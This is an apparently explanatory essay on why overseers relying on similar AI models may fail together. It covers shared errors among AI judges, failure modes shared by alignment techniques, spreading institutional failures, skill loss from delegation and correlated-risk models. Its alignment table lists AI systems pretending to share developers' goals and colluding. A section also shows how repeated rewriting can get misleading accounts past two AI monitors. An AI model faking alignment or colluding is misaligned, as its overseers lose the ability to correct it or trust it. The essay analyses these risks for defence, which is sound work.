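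Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The researchers couldn't make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities, so they don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the favouritism. Their similarity scores come only from multiple-choice questions.

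### Tests with newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether panels of AI judges give independent opinions. Each judge saw two responses to a prompt and had to pick the better one. The panels below all judged the same 400 pairs. "Open-weight" means anyone can download the model.

| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Average correlation of errors | Accuracy of majority vote |
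|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 within the Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues didn't identify the cause.

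High correlation doesn't necessarily make a panel worse, since the most correlated panel in the table was also the most accurate. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that two of its judges would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, while two small models would both be wrong on about 16%. A leading model and a small one would both be wrong on roughly 4% to 5%, even though the small one is wrong a third of the time, so a weak but different check can be about as useful as a second strong one.

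On 300 pairs about safety, the same three leading models averaged only 71% accuracy, and their majority vote scored 68%, slightly worse than asking one of them at random.

Most other recent tests point the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on about 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the correct answer often lost the vote. A court that checked an AI legal opinion by asking several other models could easily become more confident in a mistake.

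The details are less settled. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.59 between different small models on estimation questions, but couldn't confirm Kim and colleagues' finding that models of the same family are more alike than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found some shared errors between companies' models, but it used only 46 questions, and the result of at least one comparison could have been due to chance. Some patterns also have trivial causes. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined which questions 24 models tended to get wrong together. The largest pattern beyond overall skill came from one small model's tendency to pick particular answer letters.

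### Questions with no right answer

Newspapers also have to decide what to investigate, and those decisions can't be scored against known correct answers. If several newsrooms ask AI models for story ideas and get the same five, everything else may go unexamined.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two models wrote overlapping phrases for an iPhone case advertisement, and most metaphors for time compared it to a river.

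Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two responses to the same request will look similar because they share a topic and format. They found that responses expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 70% to 72%, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported. Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original data were still two to three times as likely to exceed 80% similarity as pairs with different ideas.

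The original study also had no human responses for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Wenger and Kenett (2025), quoted by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request made responses more varied by several measures, though it didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. So newsrooms that use the same models could probably reduce the overlap a little by asking different questions.

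### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

Overseers could also buy different models that share a weakness because their developers trained them in the same way. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far this might apply to alignment techniques, the methods developers use or propose to make AI systems behave as intended. They reviewed seven:

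- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for responses that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another AI model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
- Debate rewards an AI system for winning an argument against another in front of a human judge.
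- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks between weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined result.

A failure mode, in their sense, is a condition under which a technique has a real chance of failing to provide safety. They considered seven of these too:

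| Failure mode | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or lost performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, possibly debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| AI pretends to share its developers' goals from early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
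| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification, possibly Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure modes, so using all three adds less protection than it seems to. They are also the cheapest to use. Scientist AI avoids most of their problems but would probably perform worse for the foreseeable future. Competition therefore pushes developers towards the techniques that are most likely to fail together. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because they clearly share only the last of the seven failure modes.

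Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and give no probabilities. They are also somewhat inconsistent about iterated amplification, later describing it as free of the problems that the cheap techniques share. They left out monitoring and other controls that apply after training, which might fail for different reasons.

### When someone is trying to get past the checks

The experiments above measured unintentional mistakes. A capable adversary can make normally independent safeguards fail together by searching for an attack that gets past all of them.

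Suppose an auditor's AI model and a regulator's each miss 10% of misleading accounts. If their errors are independent, only 1% of such accounts get past both. But a company that could use both models privately might keep rewriting its accounts until they passed both. If each version independently had a 1% chance of passing, the company would have about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 versions. The two models' errors would still appear independent in an ordinary test.

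Real drafts would resemble each other, so 100 might not be enough to find one that passes, but an AI system could write thousands and learn from each rejection. The company could run the same search unintentionally if it routinely keeps whichever wording the checking software approves. Low correlation on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that the checks protect against anyone who can practise on them first.

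### The gap between similar models and failed overseers

These experiments tested AI models rather than institutions. Shared wrong answers show that AI checks are not independent, but not that people have lost control. A regulator whose staff read the bank's records themselves can notice that the model is wrong, overrule it and stop using it. Whether staff would do so matters more for gradual disempowerment than the error rate does, and none of the experiments tested it.

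The danger from a shared model depends on how much each overseer has delegated to it. If overseers use the model only to decide which files to open first, its blind spots delay some discoveries. If they never open the files it has cleared, they all share its blind spots.

A shared model can also make recovery easier. When its developer corrects an error, every overseer that uses the model benefits at once, while a dozen different models might each need a separate correction. But somebody has to notice the error first, which is less likely if every overseer uses the same model to check for errors.

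### Auditing a set of overseers

To find out how separate a group of overseers really is, we can list what each one relies on. The list should cover at least the vendor that supplies its software, the AI model inside that software, the data it examines, and the people who review the results. For the bank's overseers, an imaginary audit might look like this:

| Overseer | Vendor | Model | Data | Reviewers |
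|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | P | A | Bank's filings | Outside consultancy |
| Auditor | Q | A | Bank's filings | Same consultancy |
| Newspaper | R | B | Bank's filings | Its own reporters |
| Consumer charity | None | None | Customers' complaints | Its own caseworkers |
| Number of distinct entries | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The four overseers use three vendors but only two models and two sources of data. An error in model A would affect both the regulator and the auditor. False filings by the bank could mislead everyone except the charity, even if the others all used different models. The charity is probably the most valuable addition to the group, although its methods are the least sophisticated. In a fault tree, model A and the bank's filings should each count as a single possible failure.

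AI models with different names may not give independent answers. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. An audit should therefore test overseers for shared errors as well as list the models they use.

One way to check is to plant the same errors in the material that each overseer reviews. Suppose the regulator and the auditor each receive the same 200 planted errors and each miss 20. If their misses were independent, about two errors would get past both. If 15 get past both, the auditor caught only 5 of the 20 that the regulator missed, rather than the 18 expected from its overall catch rate. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for panels of AI judges, using a small set of trusted examples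 to find shared mistakes. The overseers' staff should take part in the test too, since they may catch what the models miss.

Existing audits usually examine one system at a time. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that there has been little research on what happens when several firms use the same one. A wider audit would need vendors' cooperation, because a customer often can't tell which model is inside a product. If vendor R replaced model B with model A in a routine update, three of the bank's four overseers would depend on the same model without any of them having decided to.

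## Following failures that spread and become hard to reverse

Competitive pressure and shared AI models can make many overseers fail together even if they never affect one another. But one overseer's failure can also cause another's. Suppose a newspaper can no longer afford reporters and stops covering council meetings. With nobody watching, the council may then stop checking its contractors.

Failures that spread from one institution to another call for different protection than failures with a common cause. A thick wall between two warehouses can stop a fire in one from reaching the other, but it won't help if the same careless electrician wired both. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* recommends "firewalls" between the economy, the state and culture, including capital controls, limits on companies' political speech, and self-governing cultural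 institutions. A limit on political spending might stop an automated company from buying looser rules, but it wouldn't stop the ministry that writes the rules from replacing its own staff with cheaper software.

If companies and ministries drop oversight in the same decade, we can't tell from the timing alone which mechanism was responsible. We could learn more by comparing countries that strictly limit corporate political spending with similar countries that don't. If ministries drop oversight equally fast in both groups, lobbying probably isn't the main reason. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet.

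### Checks and balances that work in either direction

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture will reliably correct one another, because the influence between them is "agnostic to human values". For example, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both legislation and public attitudes. Cultural movements have justified legal discrimination, and governments have used their control of information to excuse seizing property. Kulveit and colleagues also note that most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI, so businesses with an interest in automation already have a way to influence culture.

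The three systems therefore don't have to drift at the same speed. If the economy drifts first, the companies that benefit have the means and a reason to make the other two drift as well.

But the checks on the tobacco industry did eventually work. Smoking among American adults has fallen by more than two thirds since the mid-1960s, after doctors, courts and legislatures turned against the industry. The correction was slow, and many people died in the meantime. So Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on checks and balances, but they don't show that the checks usually fail. Critics say that accounts like theirs leave out people's resistance when things go wrong.

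Even a correction that works can make people more dependent on the system that made it, a problem Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI-made culture needs the power to decide what is acceptable, which also lets it influence what citizens think of it. Giving voters more direct control would help restrain the government, but anything that distorts public opinion would then affect policy more directly.

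Firewalls between the state and the economy can't easily solve this problem. Blocking all influence between them would also prevent the state from helping. Limits on corporate political speech are more promising because they restrict influence in only one direction, so the government can still regulate companies. But these limits deliberately leave the state able to help the economy, and burdens shift to the state through that help.

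### From lost wages to a state that needs its taxpayers less

Kulveit and colleagues' main example of a shifted burden is redistribution. Suppose a country taxes wages and profits at 30%, a small group of owners receives all the profits, and AI then takes over most of the work while doubling total output:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
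| Tax on profits | 12 | 54 |
| Government payments to households | 0 | 28 |
| Workers' households' income after tax and payments | 42 | 42 |
| Money left for the government's other spending | 30 | 32 |

Without help, these households' income after tax would fall from 42 to 14, and they would lose most of their influence as consumers. So the government pays them 28. They are as well off as before, and the government has slightly more money for everything else. By most ordinary standards the policy is a success.

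But wages used to supply 60% of the government's revenue, so a general strike or a badly educated workforce would have sharply reduced that revenue. Wages now supply 10%. The government also provides two thirds of these households' income and can threaten to stop paying. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, economic leverage has shifted from people to the state. If profits stayed the same, ending the payments would nearly double the money available for other purposes, from 32 to 60.

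Profits would probably fall at first, because many companies sell to households, and households with less money buy less. Companies' dependence on household spending gives people some protection, but that protection weakens if companies come to sell mainly to each other, their owners or the government.

People who depend on the government can still influence it. Retired people in rich democracies often get much of their income from the state and pay little tax on wages, yet politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. The last step in the chain therefore also requires elections to lose force. The mixed evidence from oil states gives little reason to think that a change in revenue alone would cause this in an established democracy.

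Redistribution would still be better than leaving households with a third of their former income. But even when the government responds sensibly and generously, a failure in the economy could make a failure of the state more likely, which is enough for the two to be correlated.

### Weakened systems and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more violent way for failures to build up. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken the systems that society relies on. Each disruption leaves society less able to correct itself, so the next is more likely to make things worse, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

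Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices have given criminals a way into important networks, and governments watch nearly everyone. Almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone. A universal basic income could have helped, but companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it, so the rescue in the previous example never fully happens.

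A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People who no longer trust official information are hard to organise, governments are too busy with problems at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The scenario is a poor test of Kasirzadeh's most distinctive claim, that a sufficiently fragile society could collapse after only a "modest perturbation". Simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better test would be a case in which a society collapsed after a shock that it had easily survived before the damage accumulated.

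Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a regional crisis that quickly became global. Because most economies recovered, the pandemic is stronger evidence that crises can spread quickly than that their damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build mathematical models of these feedback effects and check them against data.

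Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes the related argument that the harms from AI could interact to be much worse together than the sum of each alone. Such interaction differs from correlation, which affects how often harms coincide rather than how bad it is when they do. For example, a house fire and a burst water main may be unrelated, but the fire is far more dangerous if the burst main has left the hydrants dry. Bales argues only that a catastrophe from interacting harms is plausible enough to deserve more study, and he deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence.

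Collapse also differs from lasting disempowerment. In a collapse, data centres and automated factories may stop working, and the survivors might have more say over a much poorer world. In lasting disempowerment, the factories keep running, but people have no say in what gets made. Blackouts and market crashes would be warning signs of collapse, but disempowerment could arrive during an economic boom. Emergency generators would help against collapse and do almost nothing about disempowerment. Evidence that one is likely therefore shouldn't automatically count as evidence for the other.

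One ending could still make the other more likely. A country whose people had forgotten how to run a power grid without AI would recover from a blackout slowly, if at all.

### Failures that last until the next one

Failures add up only if they last. If a court fails this year and recovers before the regulator fails next year, the failures never overlap, and each institution can help repair the other.

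Suppose a country has ten main overseers and loses control if eight are out of action at once. Each works for ten years on average before it fails, and the failures and repairs are independent. In the long run, the chance of finding at least eight out of action at any given moment depends on how long repairs take:

| Average repair time | Average number out of action | Chance that at least eight are |
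|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 | About 1 in 5.6 million |
| 10 years | 5 | 5.5% |
| 40 years | 8 | 68% |

A working overseer has the same chance of failing in every row, and no failure makes another more likely. Slow repair alone is enough to make an extremely improbable event the normal state of affairs. An assessment that measures only how often institutions fail could therefore miss most of the risk.

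Repairs may also slow down as failures accumulate. The city council that dismissed its housing-benefit staff could borrow some from a neighbouring city. But if the neighbour has also dismissed its staff, both cities have to train new people, which takes much longer. A country could therefore move from the top row of the table towards the bottom without its overseers becoming any more likely to fail.

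*Policy myopia* calls a similar process a "capacity cascade". Emergencies repeatedly pull experts away from long-term work until many of them leave. Once expertise falls below some threshold, institutions don't rebuild it, because rebuilding has to compete for money with the latest crisis and with AI systems that already do the job. This seems plausible, but nobody knows where the threshold is for any real institution.

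### A model of skill and reliance on AI

A person who relies on AI may lose skill, which gives them more reason to rely on it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop mathematically for one person who does many similar tasks.

The person has a skill level θ between 0 and 1 and delegates a proportion p of the tasks. The AI has a fixed skill level a. Someone with skill θ has an average error score of (1 − θ)² on each task, so a skill of 0.4 gives an error score of 0.36. The two variables change as follows:

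dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, skill grows through the tasks people do themselves and decays through the tasks they delegate, with Δ setting how strong the decay is. In the second, people delegate more when the AI makes smaller errors than they do and less when it makes larger ones, with κ setting how quickly they adjust. The factors in front of the square brackets keep both variables between 0 and 1.

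If the proportion of tasks delegated, p, stayed fixed, skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) regardless of its starting level. With Δ at 2, someone who always delegated 30% of tasks would end up with a skill of about 0.54.

When people adjust how much they delegate, there are two stable outcomes. They either have full skill and delegate nothing or have no skill and delegate everything. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome.

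Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is again 2. For a person who is exactly as good as the AI, the boundary is at one third of tasks. Someone who starts by delegating 30% eventually becomes fully skilled, while someone who starts at 35% loses the skill altogether. This is path dependence, where two people with the same ability and the same AI can end up at opposite extremes because of a small difference in how much they delegate at first. Less skilled people are more vulnerable because they cross the boundary at a lower level of delegation.

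Better AI narrows the range of starting conditions from which people become fully skilled. A person who starts with a skill of 0.5 and initially delegates 20% of tasks becomes fully skilled if the AI's skill is also 0.5, but ends up with no skill if the AI's skill is 0.8.

Delegation can still look like a good decision for some time. Take a person with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 40% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5:

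| | Error score at the start | Error score in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.36 | 0 |
| Delegates and adjusts | 0.316 | 0.25 |

Delegating cuts errors by about 12% on the first day, and the person's results will eventually be better still, so they could detect the harm only by comparing themselves with someone who had practised alone. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates some tasks eventually does worse than they would have by working alone, at the latest by the time they would have become better than the AI on their own. Even people on the safe side of the boundary are held back, though they eventually catch up.

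With very good AI, performance suffers very little in the long run. If the AI's skill is 0.9, complete delegation leads to an error score of only 0.01. An employer who looked only at results would have almost no reason to object, but the staff would be just as unable to check the AI's work or take over the work again.

### What the model assumes

Huang and Vishnoi have not calibrated the model to real people. They explain how to estimate its quantities, but their worked example uses made-up data. The boundary at one third comes from values chosen for illustration, so it is not advice about how much work to delegate.

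The equations were chosen partly because they are easy to analyse. In the basic model, practice alone eventually leads to perfect skill, people learn nothing from delegated work, and they judge the AI's ability correctly. The first assumption especially favours practice. If nobody could ever become as good as the AI, delegating might always produce better results, although it would still erode skill.

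Huang and Vishnoi also relaxed some of the assumptions, using proofs and simulations. If people learn from the AI's work as strongly as they forget through disuse, the bad outcome improves from no skill to half the AI's skill. If people overestimate the AI, more of them end up in the bad outcome. The pattern of two outcomes separated by a boundary persisted, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular equation.

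In experiments on writing, programming and mathematics, AI improved people's immediate results but left them remembering less or doing worse without it. These results support the idea that delegation can weaken skill, but they don't show that a boundary exists or that anybody who crosses it stays on the other side. Testing this properly would require following people for months, regularly giving them random tasks to do without AI, and checking whether those who started on opposite sides of the estimated boundary diverged in skill.

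### When an institution loses a skill

The model describes a single learner, but an institution can also regain a lost skill by hiring. An insurer whose staff have forgotten how to assess claims can recruit people who still know how. Reversal is therefore easier than in the model, provided that someone outside the institution has kept the skill.

But each employer may stop training new experts because it assumes it can hire them from the others. If they all stop, they discover the shortage at the same time, when their current experts retire.

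A few remaining experts would make a large difference. Suppose a country needs 10,000 claims assessors, and each assessor can train one more per year, so their number doubles annually. The country would have enough in about seven years if it started with 100 and in about ten years if it started with ten, but if it started with none, it would have nobody to begin the training.

AI systems might be able to teach the skill instead, and patient, cheap tutors could make recovery much faster than one would expect from these numbers. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the loss of skills would be permanent. But the new assessors would have learned what counts as a mistake from the same kind of system whose mistakes they were supposed to catch.

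## Calculating the chance that the failures happen together

Competitive pressure, shared AI models and failures that spread between institutions all make it more likely that overseers fail together. An example can show how much this changes the odds. Suppose a country has ten overseers, and each has a 30% chance of having failed by some fixed date without recovering. These figures make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real country.

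### If the failures are independent

If the failures are independent, we can multiply their probabilities, so the chance that all ten overseers fail is 0.3^10, which is about 0.0006%, or one in 170,000.

Each of the ten overseers has a 70% chance of working, so the chance that all ten work is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. That leaves about a 97% chance that at least one fails.

For eight or more failures, we also have to count the possible combinations. There are 45 ways to choose eight overseers out of ten, and ten ways to choose nine:

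- Exactly eight fail: 45 × 0.3^8 × 0.7^2 = 0.145%
- Exactly nine fail: 10 × 0.3^9 × 0.7 = 0.014%
- All ten fail: 0.3^10 = 0.0006%

These add up to about 0.16%, or one in 630. If a catastrophe needed eight failures, someone who trusted this calculation would probably consider other risks more pressing.

### If the failures share a cause

Now suppose that all ten overseers face the same pressure to drop oversight. There is a 25% chance that the pressure is high, in which case each overseer has a 90% chance of failing. Otherwise it is low, and each has a 10% chance. Each overseer's overall chance of failing is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so anyone who studied a single overseer would still find a 30% chance of failure.

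Once we know the level of pressure, the failures in this example are independent again. We can therefore calculate the answer for high and low pressure separately, then average the two answers according to how likely each level is:

P(all ten fail) = 0.25 × 0.9^10 + 0.75 × 0.1^10 = 8.7%

Almost all of this comes from the first term, because ten failures under low pressure are extremely unlikely. The common cause makes it about 15,000 times as likely that all ten overseers fail, without making any single overseer less reliable.

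The same method gives the other results. The probability that no overseer fails is 0.25 × 0.1^10 + 0.75 × 0.9^10, or about 26%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 74%. Under high pressure, eight or more overseers fail 93% of the time. Under low pressure this almost never happens, so the overall chance is about 0.25 × 0.93, or 23%.

| Catastrophe requires at least | Independent failures | Common cause |
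|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 97% | 74% |
| 3 failures | 62% | 30% |
| 4 failures | 35% | 26% |
| 5 failures | 15% | 25% |
| 8 failures | 0.16% | 23% |
| 10 failures | 0.0006% | 8.7% |

Correlation reduces the risk in the upper rows and increases it in the lower ones. Both columns average three failures, but the common cause makes failures tend to happen together. With independent failures, exactly three is the most likely result, at 27%. With the common cause, exactly three failures happen only 4% of the time, because usually either about one overseer fails or about nine do. This lowers the risk if a single failure is enough for catastrophe, because it is more common for no overseer to fail, but raises the risk if catastrophe takes many failures.

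The threshold also matters less in the right-hand column, where failures share a common cause. If failures are independent, raising the threshold from four failures to eight cuts the risk from 35% to 0.16%, so people who disagree about the threshold will disagree greatly about the risk. With the common cause, the same change cuts the risk only from 26% to 23%.

### Measuring the correlation

Take any two of the ten overseers. Both fail with probability 0.25 × 0.9^2 + 0.75 × 0.1^2 = 21%, compared with 0.3^2 = 9% if they were independent. The correlation between two failures that each have probability p is:

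correlation = (P(both fail) − p^2) / (p × (1 − p)) = (0.21 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.57

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two overseers always fail together or not at all.

If we discover that one overseer has failed, the chance that pressure is high rises from 25% to 75%, since 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.75. The chance that another particular overseer has also failed then rises from 30% to 70%.

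Statisticians call this kind of model a Bernoulli mixture. *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios* (Doria, Luciano and Semeraro, 2022) uses one to study how many credit-card holders default at the same time. There, the chance of failure, Q, varies continuously instead of taking only two values, but the chance that k particular borrowers all default is still the average of Q^k. The correlation is the variance of Q divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average of Q. For a given p, failures are therefore more correlated when Q differs more between good times and bad.

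The model leaves out failures that spread from one institution to another. In the model, once the pressure is known, a newspaper's failure doesn't make the council more likely to fail. If such spreading is common, the 8.7% is incomplete even if all the inputs are right.

### Limits that hold whatever the connection

Even if we know nothing about how the failures are connected, the chance that all ten overseers fail together is at most 30%, because they can't all fail more often than any one of them does. The chance is 30% if they always fail together, and zero if, for instance, two of them never fail at the same time.

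For n overseers with different chances of failing, the general limits are:

max(0, sum of the chances − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ smallest chance

largest chance ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, sum of the chances)

The lower limit on the chance that all ten fail together is zero in our example, but it can be much higher when overseers are unreliable. If each had a 95% chance of failing, each would work only 5% of the time. Even if no two ever worked at the same time, they would cover only 50% of the time, so all ten would fail at least half the time.

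The limit is different if the catastrophe requires at least eight of the ten overseers to fail, rather than all of them. Across 100 countries like the one in the example, each overseer would fail in 30, making 300 failures in total. If failures always came in groups of exactly eight, there would be enough for 37.5 countries. The chance of eight or more failures can therefore be as high as 37.5%, which is more than the 30% chance that any particular overseer fails.

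These limits are reliable but often too wide to help much. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten AI safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% if they always fail together. In that case, the ten techniques combined offer less protection than a single technique with a 1% chance of failing.

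### The same correlation can hide different risks

Knowing each overseer's chance of failing and the correlation between failures isn't enough to calculate the chance that the failures happen together. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) show this for loan defaults in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*. They found a way to describe every possible pattern of defaults with a given chance of default and a given correlation, provided that all borrowers are interchangeable. There are usually a great many such patterns, and they can imply very different losses.

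Their approach also gives a wide range for the ten overseers. If each has a 30% chance of failing and the correlation is 0.57, the chance that all ten fail could be anywhere from 0% to about 21%, and the chance that at least eight fail could be anywhere from 3% to 34%.

For example, suppose that 59% of the time none of the ten overseers fail, 30% of the time seven fail, and 11% of the time eight fail, with every overseer equally likely to be in the failing group. Each overseer still fails 30% of the time, and the correlation between any two is still 0.57. But all ten never fail together, so this country's risk of catastrophe would be zero if catastrophe required ten failures, and 41% if it required seven.

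To get a single answer, we have to assume something about how the common cause works.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have this problem with backup equipment. A plant may have several pumps that can each cool the reactor, but one bad maintenance procedure could disable them all.

The beta-factor model divides each component's chance of failing into two parts. A fraction called β (beta) comes from causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. If β is 10% in our example, the shared part is 10% of 30%, or 3%. The probability that all ten overseers fail is therefore about 3%, which is 5,000 times what it would be if they failed independently.

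This shared part sets a minimum for the risk. With β at 10%, the chance that all overseers fail is 10.5% for two overseers, 5.1% for three and 3.0% for ten. Adding a thousand more would leave it at 3%, because the shared cause would disable those too.

The model suits overseers that all depend completely on one thing, such as an AI system that approves files none of them will open. It needs only one extra number, so it is useful when data are scarce. But it assumes that the shared cause, when it occurs, makes every overseer fail. That seems too pessimistic for competitive pressure, which some overseers would probably resist.

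The calculated chance also depends on which components an analyst groups together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components that have a high potential to fail together, usually because they share features such as a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment. It has warned that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure. An analyst who grouped French and Brazilian courts because both are courts could likewise overestimate their potential to fail together.

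### The one-factor model

Banks face a milder version of the problem. Most borrowers repay their loans in a normal year, but many may default together in a recession. The standard model of this comes from *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002), which builds on notes Vasicek wrote in 1987 and 1991.

In his model, a company defaults if its assets end up worth less than it owes. A score X measures how well each company is doing:

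X = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Z

Y is a factor that affects every company, such as the state of the economy, and Z is that company's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ρ (rho) sets how much the shared factor matters. Each company defaults if its score falls below a cut-off that gives the right average chance of default, p. For a given value of Y, the chance is:

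p(Y) = N((N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ))

Here N is the proportion of a bell curve below a given value, and N⁻¹ reverses the calculation. As in the two-level example, defaults are independent once we know Y. Vasicek calculates the losses under each possible state of the economy and weights them by that state's probability.

For overseers, X could stand for how well each institution is holding out, and Y for the conditions they all face. To match the correlation of 0.57 between failures, ρ has to be about 0.79. ρ is higher because it is the correlation between the underlying scores, and many differences in score don't change whether an overseer fails. Each overseer then has a 12% chance of failing in typical conditions, a 79% chance if conditions are one standard deviation worse, and a 99.7% chance if they are two standard deviations worse.

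Vasicek's example shows how much a shared factor can matter to a bank. Each of the bank's loans has a 1% chance of default, ρ is 0.4, and the bank wants enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.1% of outcomes. It needs capital equal to 11 standard deviations of its losses, or about 30% of the portfolio. Someone who assumed that losses followed a bell curve would set aside 3.1 standard deviations, or about 9%.

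The one-factor model is better than the beta-factor model when pressure varies in strength and some overseers may withstand it. It still assumes a single shared factor, equal correlation between every pair, and bell curves throughout. Vasicek found that his model's curve fitted a simulation of 479 actual loans with fourteen shared factors reasonably well, so assuming one factor may be less restrictive than it looks. But he compared his model with another model, not with a record of real losses. His formula for very large portfolios also requires that no small group of loans dominates the rest, and a country's army may well dominate its other overseers.

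### How much the choice of model matters

The models below all give each overseer a 30% chance of failing. In all but the independent model, the failures have a correlation of 0.57. In the beta-factor model, this requires a β of about 66%.

| Model | At least 1 fails | At least 4 fail | At least 8 fail | All 10 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | 35% | 0.16% | 0.0006% |
| High or low pressure | 74% | 26% | 23% | 8.7% |
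| One-factor | 57% | 35% | 18% | 9.4% |
| Beta-factor | 80% | 22% | 20% | 20% |

The three correlated models give similar probabilities for eight or more failures, from 18% to 23%. Their probabilities for all ten differ by a factor of two, because the shared cause in the beta-factor model always produces all ten failures together. This is another reason to prefer a threshold to a condition that requires every failure.

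Doria and colleagues also think that accurate estimates of p and the correlation usually matter more than the model's exact shape. They rely on earlier work suggesting that the shape makes a significant difference only in about the worst 1% of outcomes. With the smooth distribution they use for Q, the chance that all ten overseers fail would be 9.0%, very close to the one-factor result. But someone studying a permanent catastrophe may care about almost nothing except that worst 1%, whereas a bank can often tolerate a poor estimate of it.

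An analyst could also combine the beta-factor and one-factor models by treating everyone who relies entirely on one AI system as a single overseer, then applying the one-factor model to the overseers that remain.

### The effective number of independent overseers

"Ten overseers" sounds reassuring, so it helps to ask how many independent overseers would give the same protection. Call this the effective number. If it is m, then m independent overseers would all fail as often as the real ones do:

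p^m = P(all fail), so m = ln P(all fail) / ln p

In the example with high or low pressure, m = ln 0.087 / ln 0.3, or about 2.0. The ten overseers protect the country from complete failure about as well as two independent ones, which would both fail 9% of the time. In the beta-factor version, m is only about 1.3.

Statisticians often use another definition, based on how much the number of failures varies. For n overseers with correlation r between each pair, it is:

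effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

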